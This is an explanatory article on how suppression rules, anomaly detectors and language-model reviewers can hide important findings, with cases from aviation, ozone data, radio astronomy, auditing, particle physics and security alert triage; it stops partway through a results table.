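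It is less certain that the controller would have reacted. He was still responsible for monitoring the flight but had stopped after handing it over to the tower. He apparently didn't notice a simpler warning that appeared on another of his screens six seconds before the crash and stayed on for at least 23 seconds afterwards. Unlike that warning, though, the muted one would have made a sound.

The cockpit system also gave the crew a chance to avoid the crash. It announced "minimums" twelve seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground by about 450 feet if the captain had broken off the landing then. The first officer did not call for him to do so until six seconds later. An earlier warning from the ground would have given the crew more time, but they might have ignored that too.

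The FAA restored the ground system 17 days after the crash, once technicians had adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. Guam then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, far fewer than the 288 a day that the process industry accepts for one operator. The NTSB gives no figure for the period before the muting, when there may have been many more. Still, the FAA brought the number down within weeks of the crash, so it could probably have done so at some point in the previous four years.

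The FAA re-certified all 193 sites that had the warning system and found that nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar at one of them, in Fayetteville, North Carolina. Test flights at 23 sites revealed a muted area at Florence, South Carolina, that the FAA had not known about. Until then, inspectors of a new radar had not been required to check the warning system.

### The Antarctic ozone data

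The best-known story about a plausibility limit concerns the ozone hole, the severe loss of ozone high above Antarctica each southern spring. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in ozone over their station at Halley Bay. A NASA satellite had been mapping ozone worldwide since 1978. According to the popular story, NASA's software had discarded the low values as errors, and NASA scientists found the hole in their data only after reading the British paper.

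The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to find out whether this was true. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), he describes asking colleagues and others who had heard the story, none of whom could provide any facts. He then received a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters blamed the story on a colleague's wrong answer in a television interview, about work the colleague was not directly involved in.

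McPeters explained that the software never simply deleted measurements. The instrument made about 50 million a year, and some were bound to be faulty, so the software flagged suspicious ones. These included any value below 180 Dobson units, because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. (Dobson units measure the total ozone above a point on the ground. If 300 units were compressed into a layer of pure ozone at sea-level pressure, it would be about 3 millimetres thick.)

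In July 1984, the team was processing data from October 1983 when the number of flags suddenly rose. To rule out an instrument fault, it compared the values with its only ground measurements for that period, from the South Pole station. The station had reported 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The ground data looked normal and the satellite data looked wrong, so the team was reluctant to trust its own results. It later turned out that the station had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

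*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes other delays. Slow computers and poor data links had put the processing about nine months behind. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley Bay, but his letter went to a centre that was not directly involved with satellites. NASA had not yet processed the relevant data anyway.

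In October 1984, new measurements from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's low values. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper came out, and presented the first map of the hole in August 1985.

The later account gives a different reason for the flags. To calculate ozone, the software relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, and it could not reliably process values far outside that range. Bhartia and McPeters write that this caused a "large rejection of data over Antarctica", so the popular story has some basis. Both reasons may have applied. The difference matters for a fix, because removing a limit is easier than extending a method. The team had to extrapolate from its two lowest profiles to get usable values, so the first maps were not exact, although their basic patterns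 matched those of later versions.

Both accounts come from NASA scientists who were involved and had a reputation to defend. But the satellite data survived. In 1986, Richard Stolarski and colleagues used them to show that the springtime decline extended across the Antarctic region, which they could not have done if the software had deleted the low values.

The backlog and the faulty ground data seem to have delayed the discovery more than the flags did. The flags even helped, because the sudden rise in their number prompted the team to look. Other monitoring teams could likewise count how many findings each rule suppresses and investigate when the number changes. This would not have worked at Guam, because the software produced no alerts in the muted area.

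### Keeping data for a second search

NASA's flags were a reversible form of suppression because the data stayed in storage and people could search them again with different rules. Suppression is irreversible if the system deletes the data or never records them. In particle colliders, automatic triggers discard most collisions almost immediately because there are far too many to store. Many systems do both. For example, a security camera that saves only the clips in which its software detected movement keeps those clips for another search but loses the rest of the footage.

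Astronomers discovered fast radio bursts, flashes of radio waves that typically last a few thousandths of a second, because an observatory had kept its old data. On 24 August 2001, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded one during a survey of the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own. The survey was designed to find pulsars, collapsed stars that send out regular pulses, and nobody noticed the single flash. Years later, Duncan Lorimer and his student David Narkevic searched the stored data for individual pulses and found the burst. They published the discovery with colleagues in 2007.

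The burst's lower frequencies arrived later than its higher ones, as happens when radio waves pass through thin, electrically charged gas. The delay was much longer than the gas in our galaxy could cause, so the burst probably came from far outside it.

Whether a suppressed finding can be recovered depends on how much detail the archive keeps. The survey that recorded this burst had kept its radio measurements, at about a thousand samples a second. If it had kept only the rejected pulsar candidates, the burst might not have been among them, because the original search was for repeating signals. One-second averages would have taken up far less space, but would probably have diluted the burst too much to detect.

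Old data also helped astronomers test the discovery. In 2011, Sarah Burke-Spolaor and colleagues reported 16 similar-looking signals in archived Parkes observations. These signals clearly came from Earth, which raised doubts about the first burst. Astronomers later traced signals of this type to people opening the observatory's microwave ovens while the ovens were running. The signals appeared in all 13 of the telescope's beams, whereas the 2001 burst had appeared in only a few. At the height of the doubts, a rule that discarded every signal with this general shape would have been easy to justify, but it would also have removed the real bursts.

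Better software can also find more in the same data. In 2018, researchers from the Breakthrough Listen project, which searches for signs of intelligent life, ran a neural network on observations of a repeating source of fast radio bursts. An earlier search of those observations had found 21 bursts, and the network found another 72.

Storage costs money, and someone has to spend time searching the archive. A discovery may also come too late for people to do much about it. Lorimer's team found the burst more than five years after the telescope recorded it, and 90 hours of further observations showed no others. If someone had noticed it in 2001, other telescopes could have looked for a fading source straight away.

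For flight 801, a warning would have been useful for about a minute. Investigators could reconstruct the missing alert afterwards, which could help only future passengers. Astronomers can often wait years for a finding from a sky survey, but control room operators may need one within seconds. Before relying on stored data as a safeguard, designers of a suppression rule need to compare how soon someone will search the data with how long a finding stays useful.

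## Detecting findings that fit no known category

A suppression rule removes the kinds of finding that somebody chose to remove, but a classifier can also drop a kind of event that nobody had thought of, because it learns from events that people have already labelled. Suppose a model sorts new lights in the sky into supernovae, variable stars and asteroids. Its three probabilities must add up to 100%, with no option for "none of these". A new type of explosion might get 50% for supernova, 40% for variable star and 10% for asteroid. An astronomer who asks only for objects with a supernova probability above 90% would not see it.

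The model can also be wrong with high confidence. It learns which features separate the known classes, and it may ignore the feature that distinguishes a new event. People make similar mistakes. In January 2025, the Minor Planet Center, which catalogues small bodies in the Solar System, listed a new near-Earth object. Croft (2026) reports in *The Robots are Coming* that astronomers soon recognised its orbit as that of a rocket stage carrying a Tesla car, and the centre withdrew the listing.

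Bom, Mahabal and colleagues (2026), in *Toward decision-aware AI for LSST-scale time-domain astronomy*, warn that a pipeline built for one purpose, such as using supernovae to study the universe's expansion, favours the events that serve that purpose. Unusual events may get too little attention unless the pipeline also includes an anomaly detector, which scores how much an event differs from ordinary data and so needs no examples of what it is supposed to find.

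### Three ways to score an anomaly

Isolation methods measure how easy it is to separate an event from the rest. An isolation forest picks a measurement at random, splits the data at a random value and repeats this until the event is on its own. In a list of payments between £10 and £50, plus one of £9,000, a random first split has a better than 99% chance of isolating the large payment, whereas a £30 payment usually takes many splits. The software repeats this with many sets of random splits, and the events that need the fewest splits on average get the highest scores.

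An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. If its training data are mostly ordinary events, it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, often calculated as a sum of squared differences:

A = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Here xᵢ is the event's i-th measurement and xᵢ′ is the rebuilt value. An event with measurements 2, 5 and 1 that is rebuilt as 2.1, 4.8 and 1.1 has a score of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. An event with measurements 2, 5 and 9 that is rebuilt as 2.3, 4.6 and 2 has a score of 0.09 + 0.16 + 49 = 49.25. Nearly all of the second score comes from the third measurement, which gives a reviewer a clue about what is odd.

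A third approach scores events by distance. A neural network turns each event into a point in a learned representation, where similar events lie close together. The score is the distance to the centre of the ordinary events or, in another version, to the fifth-nearest event. The second version can miss a new kind of event that repeats. If six identical ones arrive, each has five others at distance zero, so all six get the lowest possible score.

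The result also depends on which data the detector receives. Croft describes the Anomaly Hunter for Alerts, which ran for 25 days on the Zwicky Transient Facility's alert stream and produced 87 candidates for unusual supernovae. It has separate autoencoders for an object's images, its changes in brightness and a table of its features. Objects that scored high on their brightness curve often scored low on their images, and vice versa, so a team with only one autoencoder would have missed some of the anomalies.

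### Unusual does not mean important

An anomaly score doesn't measure whether people would care about a finding. Instrument faults are often odd enough to get high scores, and they can outnumber discoveries. For example, the Rubin volunteers found nine artefacts for every real source before filtering.

An object can be real and unusual but not useful to the person searching. In one search that Croft describes, astronomers scored the brightness records of 63 million stars and found 81 new candidates with unexplained dips. The most plausible causes are clumps of material around the star or a companion with a disk passing in front of it, so all 81 could be false alarms for someone looking for giant alien structures.

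Active learning adapts the ranking to the person, so two scientists with different interests would get different lists from the same data. Researchers have used analysts' feedback to re-rank anomalies since at least 2016. The best-known version in astronomy is Astronomaly, which Michelle Lochner and Bruce Bassett published in 2021. An anomaly detector first ranks all objects, and a scientist rates some of them by how interesting they are. A second model learns from these ratings to predict how the scientist would rate the rest, and the software re-ranks the list. If the scientist gives satellite trails the lowest rating, other satellite trails move down.

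The predicted rating is little more than a guess for objects unlike any the scientist has rated, so it makes sense to rely more on the original anomaly score for them. Otherwise a new kind of object could drop down the list because nobody has rated anything like it.

Astronomers still depend on such ratings. Bom and colleagues write that expert feedback remains essential for telling interesting outliers from artefacts and from events that are merely rare. They want people to keep the main responsibility for anomalies even as software takes over more routine decisions. But experts usually rate the findings that the model ranks highest, so the model learns most about those kinds of anomaly.

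### Which kinds of anomaly reach the reviewer

In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (October 2026) measured this problem in accounting, where auditors have to check a company's ledger for errors and fraud but can examine only a few entries in detail. They compared nine anomaly detectors on the ledgers of four real companies, with 3,461 to 279,975 entries each. In the main test, they altered 1.5% of the entries to create five kinds of anomaly: extreme amounts, extreme payment periods, accounts never used before, counterpart accounts never used before, and unusual pairs of accounts. They then looked at the first 100 entries on each detector's list.

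On the largest ledger, three detectors (two autoencoders and one that used a related statistical method) found an average of 98 anomalies in the first 100 entries. At least 95.8 of the 98 were accounts never used before, so an auditor would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds of anomaly. A nearest-neighbour detector found only 34 anomalies, but they were spread more evenly across the five kinds.

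To measure this spread, Gronewald and colleagues give each of the five kinds of anomaly a fair share of the review budget, 20 of the 100 entries, and ignore further hits of that kind. The score is the proportion of its fair share that each kind fills, averaged over the five kinds. If 96 hits are of one kind and two of another, the score is (20/20 + 2/20) / 5 = 0.22. The three detectors with 98 hits scored at most 0.226, and the nearest-neighbour detector scored at least 0.284. On three of the four company ledgers, the detector with the most hits did not have the highest fair-share score.

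This score treats all five kinds as equally important. An auditor who mainly suspects payments through new accounts may be right to prefer the list with 98 hits. When the researchers randomly varied the weights between half and twice their original values, the nearest-neighbour detector still scored highest on the largest ledger in 63% of cases.

Small technical choices made some anomalies very hard to detect. The software gave each account its own column of data, so an account that appeared only once stood out. But it represented most counterpart accounts only by how often they appeared, and no detector found more than 15% of the new counterpart accounts on any ledger.

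Gronewald and colleagues also tested the detectors on an artificial ledger of 102,429 entries, including 850 anomalies of eight kinds. With a budget of 1,000 reviews, the nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies, about 215, from six of the eight kinds. A simpler detector, which scores how rare the value in each field is, found only 67 but covered seven kinds. It had found all eight kinds by entry 1,386, compared with entry 4,641 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

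The simpler detector would still have been frustrating to use, because the rarest entries in this ledger were mostly harmless. In the run the researchers examined, at least 96 of its first 100 entries were legitimate ones on rarely used accounts, such as those for wages, rent and utilities. The same was true of four other detectors.

The nearest-neighbour detector took longest to find payments matched to an unrelated transaction. Each one can look normal on its own. Even a model trained on the correct labels found none of the 20 in its first 1,000 entries. When the researchers compared each payment with the transaction it was supposed to settle, all 20 appeared in the first 1,000. The missing information was in the link between two entries, which a detector that scores one entry at a time can't use.

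The researchers then tested feedback on the artificial ledger. They had a simulated auditor review 25 entries at a time and retrained the model after each batch except the last. As a control, they retrained the same model without the auditor's labels. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Ranking method | Anomalies in 100 reviews | Kinds found, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 40.0 | 2.7 |
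| Retrained without labels | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| Retrained with labels | 68.3 | 3.0 |

The labels helped the auditor find many more anomalies but not a wider range of them. In each run, a single kind made up 79% to 91% of the anomalies found with labels, and four of the eight kinds never appeared. This evidence is limited because it comes from three runs on one artificial ledger from the first author's own research group, and the simulated auditor never made a mistake. Even so, a team that uses active learning would be wise to count the kinds of anomaly it finds as well as the total, and to review some entries unlike those it has already labelled.

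### How the Large Hadron Collider selects collisions

Bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second inside CMS, one of two large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Each crossing counts as one event and usually contains many overlapping collisions. *Real-time Anomaly Detection in the CMS Experiment* (Zipper, 2024) puts the data rate at more than 60 terabytes a second, enough to fill a 20-terabyte hard disk in a third of a second.

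A trigger therefore selects events in two stages. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), the first stage, Level-1, decides on each event within 3.8 microseconds and cuts the rate from 40 million events a second to 100,000, or one in 400. The second stage has more time and the full detector readout, and typically saves complete records of several thousand events a second. Zipper estimates that the trigger removes more than 99.9% of the incoming data in total.

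The detector's electronics hold an event only while the first stage processes it. New data then replace it, so rejected events are permanently lost.

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) compares its anomaly detectors with the rest of the Level-1 system, a set of 141 purpose-built algorithms. An event passes if any of them selects it. Many look for signs of a particular process. Others are more general, but they require high momentum to keep the rate down, so they can miss new particles that leave little energy.

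CMS has added two anomaly detectors to this stage. AXOL1TL scores a short list of objects that the trigger has already roughly reconstructed, such as muons and jets (sprays of particles). CICADA scores an image of the energy deposited in the detector. This image is made before any reconstruction, so it includes patterns that the list of objects leaves out. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that AXOL1TL uses up to 19 objects and CICADA uses an image of 18 by 14 pixels.

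### Training and testing the anomaly triggers

Both detectors are based on autoencoders. CMS trained them on "zero-bias" data, meaning events it recorded at random without looking for any particular physics. Nearly all such events are ordinary, so the models learn what ordinary events look like.

The models also have to fit on the trigger's chips and produce a score in under 100 nanoseconds. In 2024, AXOL1TL ran only the half of its autoencoder that compresses the event, and calculated the score from the compressed numbers. For CICADA, CMS trained a small network to predict the score that the full autoencoder would give. In a talk, Kennedy (2025) reported that the small network outperformed the full autoencoder.

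Nobody can calculate the probability that an unknown kind of event is important, so the cost rule for thresholds cannot be applied here. CMS instead sets each threshold by the rate of events it lets through. To allow 1,000 events a second, for example, the threshold would be the score that only one in 40,000 random events exceeds. CMS uses five such thresholds, from "very loose" to "very tight". The anomaly triggers take little capacity from the other triggers. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that events selected only by the anomaly triggers took up less than 1% of the Level-1 rate in 2024.

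A threshold that gives the right rate today may not do so next month, because scores depend partly on how many collisions overlap in each crossing and on how the detector responds. The CMS Collaboration therefore has to monitor the rates continuously and retrain the models from time to time.

CMS first ran AXOL1TL on a copy of the final part of the Level-1 trigger. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* explains that the copy received the same live data but did not affect which events CMS kept. The team could therefore check AXOL1TL's speed and trigger rate without risking any physics data.

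Testing whether the triggers would catch something new is harder. CMS simulated events containing hypothetical particles and measured how often the events' scores exceeded each threshold. These tests cover only particles that physicists have already imagined. Pearkes (2025) also warned that the models learn from real data but are tested on simulated events, which may differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the new particles.

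The team then looked for known particles in the real events that AXOL1TL had selected. The J/ψ and the Z boson both showed up clearly in pairs of muons, although the model had no information about either. Compared with random data, the selection favoured the rarer, heavier Z boson more strongly than the J/ψ. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real physics as well as detector noise, but it does not show that the trigger would catch an unknown particle.

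### What the anomaly triggers have collected

In 2024, the two triggers selected more than four billion events, including almost 740 million that no other Level-1 algorithm would have kept. The table uses the counts that CMS published for each threshold. CICADA's totals are much smaller because it ran on only a small part of the year's data.

| Trigger and threshold | Events selected | Selected by no other algorithm | Share |
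|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 4,216 million | 738 million | 17% |
| AXOL1TL, tight | 2,617 million | 318 million | 12% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 948 million | 48 million | 5% |
| CICADA, medium | 12.5 million | 2.2 million | 17% |
| CICADA, tight | 6.5 million | 0.7 million | 10% |
| CICADA, very tight | 13.5 million | 3.5 million | 26% |

For AXOL1TL, the share of events that other algorithms would have missed falls as the threshold rises. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both AXOL1TL and CICADA favour events with many particles or a lot of energy, which the regular triggers usually keep anyway. The events with the highest anomaly scores are thus the least likely to add anything new. A better use of the allowance might be to rank only the events that every other algorithm rejects. CICADA doesn't follow this pattern at its tightest threshold, but that threshold covered more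 data than the other two, so the comparison is less direct.

CMS has since updated AXOL1TL, and the 2025 version uses the squared reconstruction error given above as its score. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that, for most simulated signals, this version catches more events than the previous one at the same total rate. ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, now also has an anomaly trigger, called GELATO. It was still running at only 1 event a second in the first stage and 0.1 in the second, with targets of 500 and 10.

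A single odd collision proves very little in particle physics, because known processes occasionally produce odd collisions too. Physicists therefore search large samples for a statistical excess rather than reviewing events one by one. The CMS Collaboration says it still has to do this analysis for the four billion new events.

Vami describes such a search of data that CMS recorded from 2016 to 2018. The researchers used five anomaly detection methods, kept the 1% of events that each method scored as most anomalous, and looked for a bump that a new particle could cause in the distribution of masses. The largest excess was 2.9 sigma, well below the five sigma that physicists usually require for a discovery. In tests with simulated signals, all five methods were more sensitive than a search with no anomaly score, but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal.

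CMS also checked that it could interpret an anomaly if it found one. Researchers applied one type of anomaly-detection method to data containing top quarks, a known particle, without labelling the top-quark events, and the method picked them out. The researchers then identified the measurements that had most influenced the anomaly score and used them to work out the particle's mass and how it decays.

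### Breakthrough Listen's candidates

In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, people inspect individual signals. Breakthrough Listen's standard radio search looks for signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces them. A signal from another planet should also drift in frequency, because both that planet and the Earth are moving.

Human technology produces huge numbers of similar signals. When using a single-dish telescope, the team therefore points it at the target for five minutes, then at a comparison position for five minutes, and does this three times. Software rejects any signal that also appears at the comparison position, since a signal from the target should disappear when the telescope points elsewhere.

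Some interference still passes by chance. Croft reports that the largest searches contain hundreds of millions of signals. If one in a million happened to appear only while the telescope was pointing at the target, 200 million signals would produce 200 false candidates. These would differ from the rest of the interference only in when they happened to appear.

Machine learning can shorten the list further. A tool called GLOBULAR groups similar signals and treats large groups as probable interference. In a search of 97 galaxies, it removed 99.3% of the false candidates that had passed the comparison test, but the search then recovered slightly fewer artificial test signals.

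Another search did not assume that the signal must be narrow and drifting. The researchers cut observations of about 800 stars with each of three receivers into roughly 100 billion small pieces. Software compared scans of each target with scans of a comparison position and kept about a million pieces. The researchers ranked these using two scores, and people inspected about 20,000, including the highest-ranked. They rejected all the candidates. The team is also testing language models for this kind of vetting.

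A reviewer can reject a candidate with confidence if positive evidence points to a human source. In 2019, a signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, passed the standard filters. Researchers then searched the archive and found dozens of similar signals at other frequencies, which showed that the candidate was interference. Software can now do much of this search by retrieving the archived signals that most resemble a new candidate.

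Without such evidence, the team observes the target again. A machine-learning search of 820 nearby stars found eight new candidates in observations that the standard software had already searched. None reappeared when the team looked again, so it could not confirm them as signs of technology. But a distant transmitter could have been off or pointing elsewhere the second time, so failing to detect a signal again does not prove it was interference.

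Reviewers also can't judge signals that the filters removed, and different filters remove different ones. A later search of the same telescope's archive found five of the machine-learning search's candidates again, along with some new ones. Testing the software on artificial signals can show how often it detects a particular kind of transmission, but Croft points out that good results on simulated signals don't show that it can detect every possible kind.

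When the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS was near its closest approach, the team observed it with the Green Bank Telescope at frequencies from 1 to 12 GHz. They could have detected a transmitter of about 0.1 watts, roughly as powerful as a mobile phone, but found no sign of one. The search would have missed a transmitter that was silent during those observations or that used other frequencies.

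## Language models as first readers of findings

Breakthrough Listen and other projects are trying out language models on candidate signals. Language models such as Gemini and Claude learn from huge amounts of text and images and answer in ordinary language. Usually, a fast detector screens the whole stream, and the language model reads only the findings the detector flags. For each one, the model writes a short reason and either escalates the finding to a person or closes it.

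A written reason is easier to check than a bare score. An astronomer who reads that a source is probably a cosmic ray because it looks like a streak can check the image for the streak. But closing a finding also suppresses it, so any important events the model wrongly closes add to those the detector has already missed.

### Why the model can't read the whole stream

Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) report in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* that a large language model takes several seconds per image, whereas an ordinary image classifier takes milliseconds. They estimate that sending all of Rubin's nightly alerts, up to about 10 million, to a commercial model could cost thousands of dollars a night. As one alternative, they suggest screening the images with a fast classifier first and giving the language model only the interesting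 or ambiguous ones.

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on telescope alerts and found that they averaged between 0.6 and 26 seconds per alert, even with several requests running at once. The most accurate configuration averaged 7.2 seconds per alert with two requests running at once. At that rate, 10 million alerts would take more than two years, and finishing them in a ten-hour night would need about 4,000 simultaneous requests.

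*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the computer network of a large company, based on Google's published descriptions of its own network. The simulated network produced 422,509 log events a day. Detectors turned these into 4,732 signals, and other software combined the signals into 85 alerts for the language model, or 0.02% of the number of events. Each call to the model took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. Processing 85 alerts therefore cost little, but a single call cost at least eight times as much as running the detectors for the whole day. At those prices, 10 million alerts would cost $8,000 to $90,000.

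Smaller models are cheaper but may not be accurate enough. The smallest model Chen and colleagues tested classified at most 22% of alerts correctly, when guessing would have given 20%.

### Two tests on telescope images

Stoppa and colleagues gave Gemini the new image, the reference image and the difference image for each candidate. The prompt also contained instructions and 15 examples from the same telescope, each with an explanation written by astronomers. Gemini classified each new candidate as real or an artefact and explained why. Its accuracy was 91.9% for the ATLAS survey, 93.4% for MeerLICHT and 94.1% for Pan-STARRS. Conventional classifiers commonly exceed 98%, but they need far more labelled examples.

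The models in AstroAlertBench had a harder task. They received similar images and some measurements from the Zwicky Transient Facility, but no worked examples. They had to choose among five classes: artefact, asteroid, supernova, variable star and active galactic nucleus (AGN), the bright centre of a galaxy where a black hole is pulling in matter. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 60.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 51.1%.

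| | Stoppa and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Real or artefact | One of five classes |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 50% | 20% |
| Test data | About 7,200 candidates from three surveys | 1,500 alerts from one survey, 300 per class |
| Examples in the prompt | 15 per survey | None |
| Source of the correct labels | Astronomers, plus survey software for many artefacts | A machine classifier |
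| Best accuracy | 94.1% | 60.6% |

The closest comparison is the first step of the five-class task, in which the models had to separate artefacts from real objects. They were right 77% to 87% of the time, but calling every alert real would have scored 80%, because four-fifths of the alerts were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 63% of the artefacts at best, and Kimi K2.5, the best model with freely available weights, recognised only 11%.

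The missing examples may explain part of the gap. When Stoppa and colleagues cut the number of examples from 15 to 3, Gemini's accuracy on MeerLICHT fell by about seven percentage points.

Neither test quite matches the job of a second-stage reader. For ATLAS and Pan-STARRS, the artefacts came from lists of detections that the surveys' own software had already rejected. A language model placed after that software would instead receive the artefacts that the software had failed to reject, which are probably harder to recognise. Gemini's average in this role could therefore be lower than 93%.

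AstroAlertBench used the high-confidence labels from ALeRCE, one of the alert brokers, as the correct answers. If ALeRCE's classifier was wrong, the benchmark marked a model's right answer as wrong. This matters most for active galactic nuclei (AGN), where no model agreed with the label more than 8% of the time. The four most accurate configurations called 91% to 93% of them variable stars. Each alert was the object's first detection, without a record of how its brightness changed over time. Chen and colleagues suggest adding such records to help distinguish AGN from variable stars.

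Chen and colleagues also conclude that the best models can exceed human accuracy, but their human baseline is very small. Five astronomers classified the same 15 alerts, although the paper's class counts for these alerts add up to 16. The astronomers' answers matched the label 31% of the time, counting "don't know" as wrong. The best astronomer got 7 alerts right and the best model got 8. A majority of the astronomers agreed with the label on only four alerts, which could mean that the alerts were too ambiguous, that some labels were wrong, or both.

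A good test result can also go out of date. About six months after their first test, Stoppa and colleagues ran it again with the same named version of Gemini, which Google had updated in the meantime. Accuracy on MeerLICHT had risen from 93.4% to 96.2%. Another update could lower accuracy, so a team that relies on a commercial model has to repeat its tests regularly.

### Whether a model's self-rating can decide what people see

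If a model's ratings of its own answers were reliable, people could check only the answers with low ratings. Stoppa and colleagues found some support for this. In a separate step, Gemini scored the coherence of each of its MeerLICHT explanations from 0 to 5, and wrong classifications tended to get lower scores. Astronomers then reviewed low-scoring cases and added a few of them to the examples in the prompt, which raised accuracy to 96.7%. Part of this gain could come from testing on the same collection that supplied the new examples.

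In AstroAlertBench, each model rated three parts of its own reasoning from 0 to 5, and most ratings were close to the maximum. In 11 of the 13 configurations, the average was at least 4 for more than 90% of alerts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave itself the highest average rating, 4.89, but classified only 42% of alerts correctly. More accurate models tended to give themselves lower ratings, so choosing the most confident model would be a mistake.

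Low ratings are useful for escalation only if they identify the errors of a particular model. The table shows what would happen if people checked every alert with an average rating below 4. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies for high and low ratings.

| Model | Accuracy | Alerts to check | Share of the model's errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning | 48.9% | 33% | 39% |
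| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 60.6% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 51.1% | 8% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 49.3% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 41.9% | 0% | 0% |

Checking a random third of the alerts would find about a third of the errors. Claude's ratings without reasoning were only slightly better, and its ratings with reasoning were no better.

Reasoning mode, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, raised Claude's accuracy by 12 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 7, but it made Claude's ratings useless for finding errors. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that reasoning also made the probabilities attached to the model's labels less reliable, so the researchers trained a separate model to estimate how likely each verdict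 was to be correct. A team that switches on reasoning therefore has to retest its escalation rule.

The two astronomy studies also asked for different ratings. Gemini scored whether a finished explanation was coherent, on a task where most of the evidence is visible in the images, so describing a source as round when the image shows a streak is clearly wrong. Chen and colleagues told the models to rate the quality of their written reasoning, not just their confidence in the class, so a careful argument for "variable star" can deserve a high rating even if the object is an AGN. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested both kinds of rating on the same alerts.

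Chen and colleagues then asked five configurations to reconsider 35 of their own low-rated alerts. Each model received its first answer again and could revise it.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning | 37% | 80% | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 51% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 46% | 54% | 6 | 3 |
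| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 29% | 31% | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 17% | 17% | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected nothing, although its average self-rating rose by 0.43. Claude may have improved because the prompts revealed the correct class. Chen and colleagues write that they did not reveal it, but the second-pass prompt they print as an example includes a field called "target_class", their name for the correct label, and an image path that contains the word "asteroid". The test needs repeating without these, in case the real prompts included them too.

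### How many attacks the model closes

Most computer security alerts are harmless, so a language model that closes them could save analysts a lot of work. But wrongly closing an alert can let an attacker continue unnoticed. Any report of the work saved must also give the model's recall on real attacks, because a model that closed every alert would save the most work while missing every attack.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs that included a multi-stage attack. They used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The model could search the logs before deciding whether to escalate or close each alert.

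The simplest of the five ways tested to organise the investigation allowed up to three searches and one decision, and it caught 60% of the attack alerts. Running three longer investigations and taking a vote caught 46%. Making the model write and answer questions to check its own decision caught 30%, although it used more than six times as much text as the simplest method.

The five methods sent only 8.5% to 14% of all alerts to analysts. Since 18% of the alerts came from the attack, every method necessarily missed some of the attack alerts.

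Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the model searched for the wrong name or hour. Four of the five methods also tended to retrieve fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

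Asking the model to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. With one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. With another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a system called AIDA. One copy of the model plans the investigation and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides. The system can close an alert only if it has either found positive evidence that the activity was harmless or completed a sufficiently thorough search. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, but the researchers tested it on the same alerts they had used to identify the errors that guided its design.

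The test is also narrow. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts, more than AIDA did, without a language model. But nobody could know this in advance on a new network, where such errors are often harmless. All the attack alerts also came from one campaign, which an analyst might have discovered from a single escalated alert, so missing 40% of the alerts does not necessarily mean missing 40% of attacks.

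Canale counted whole attacks instead. The main comparison used a simulated two-day period with 73 attacks, of which the detectors found 39. The language model then decided which of the resulting alerts to close.

| Arrangement | False alarms per day | Attacks analysts could still see |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors alone | 32.7 | 39 |
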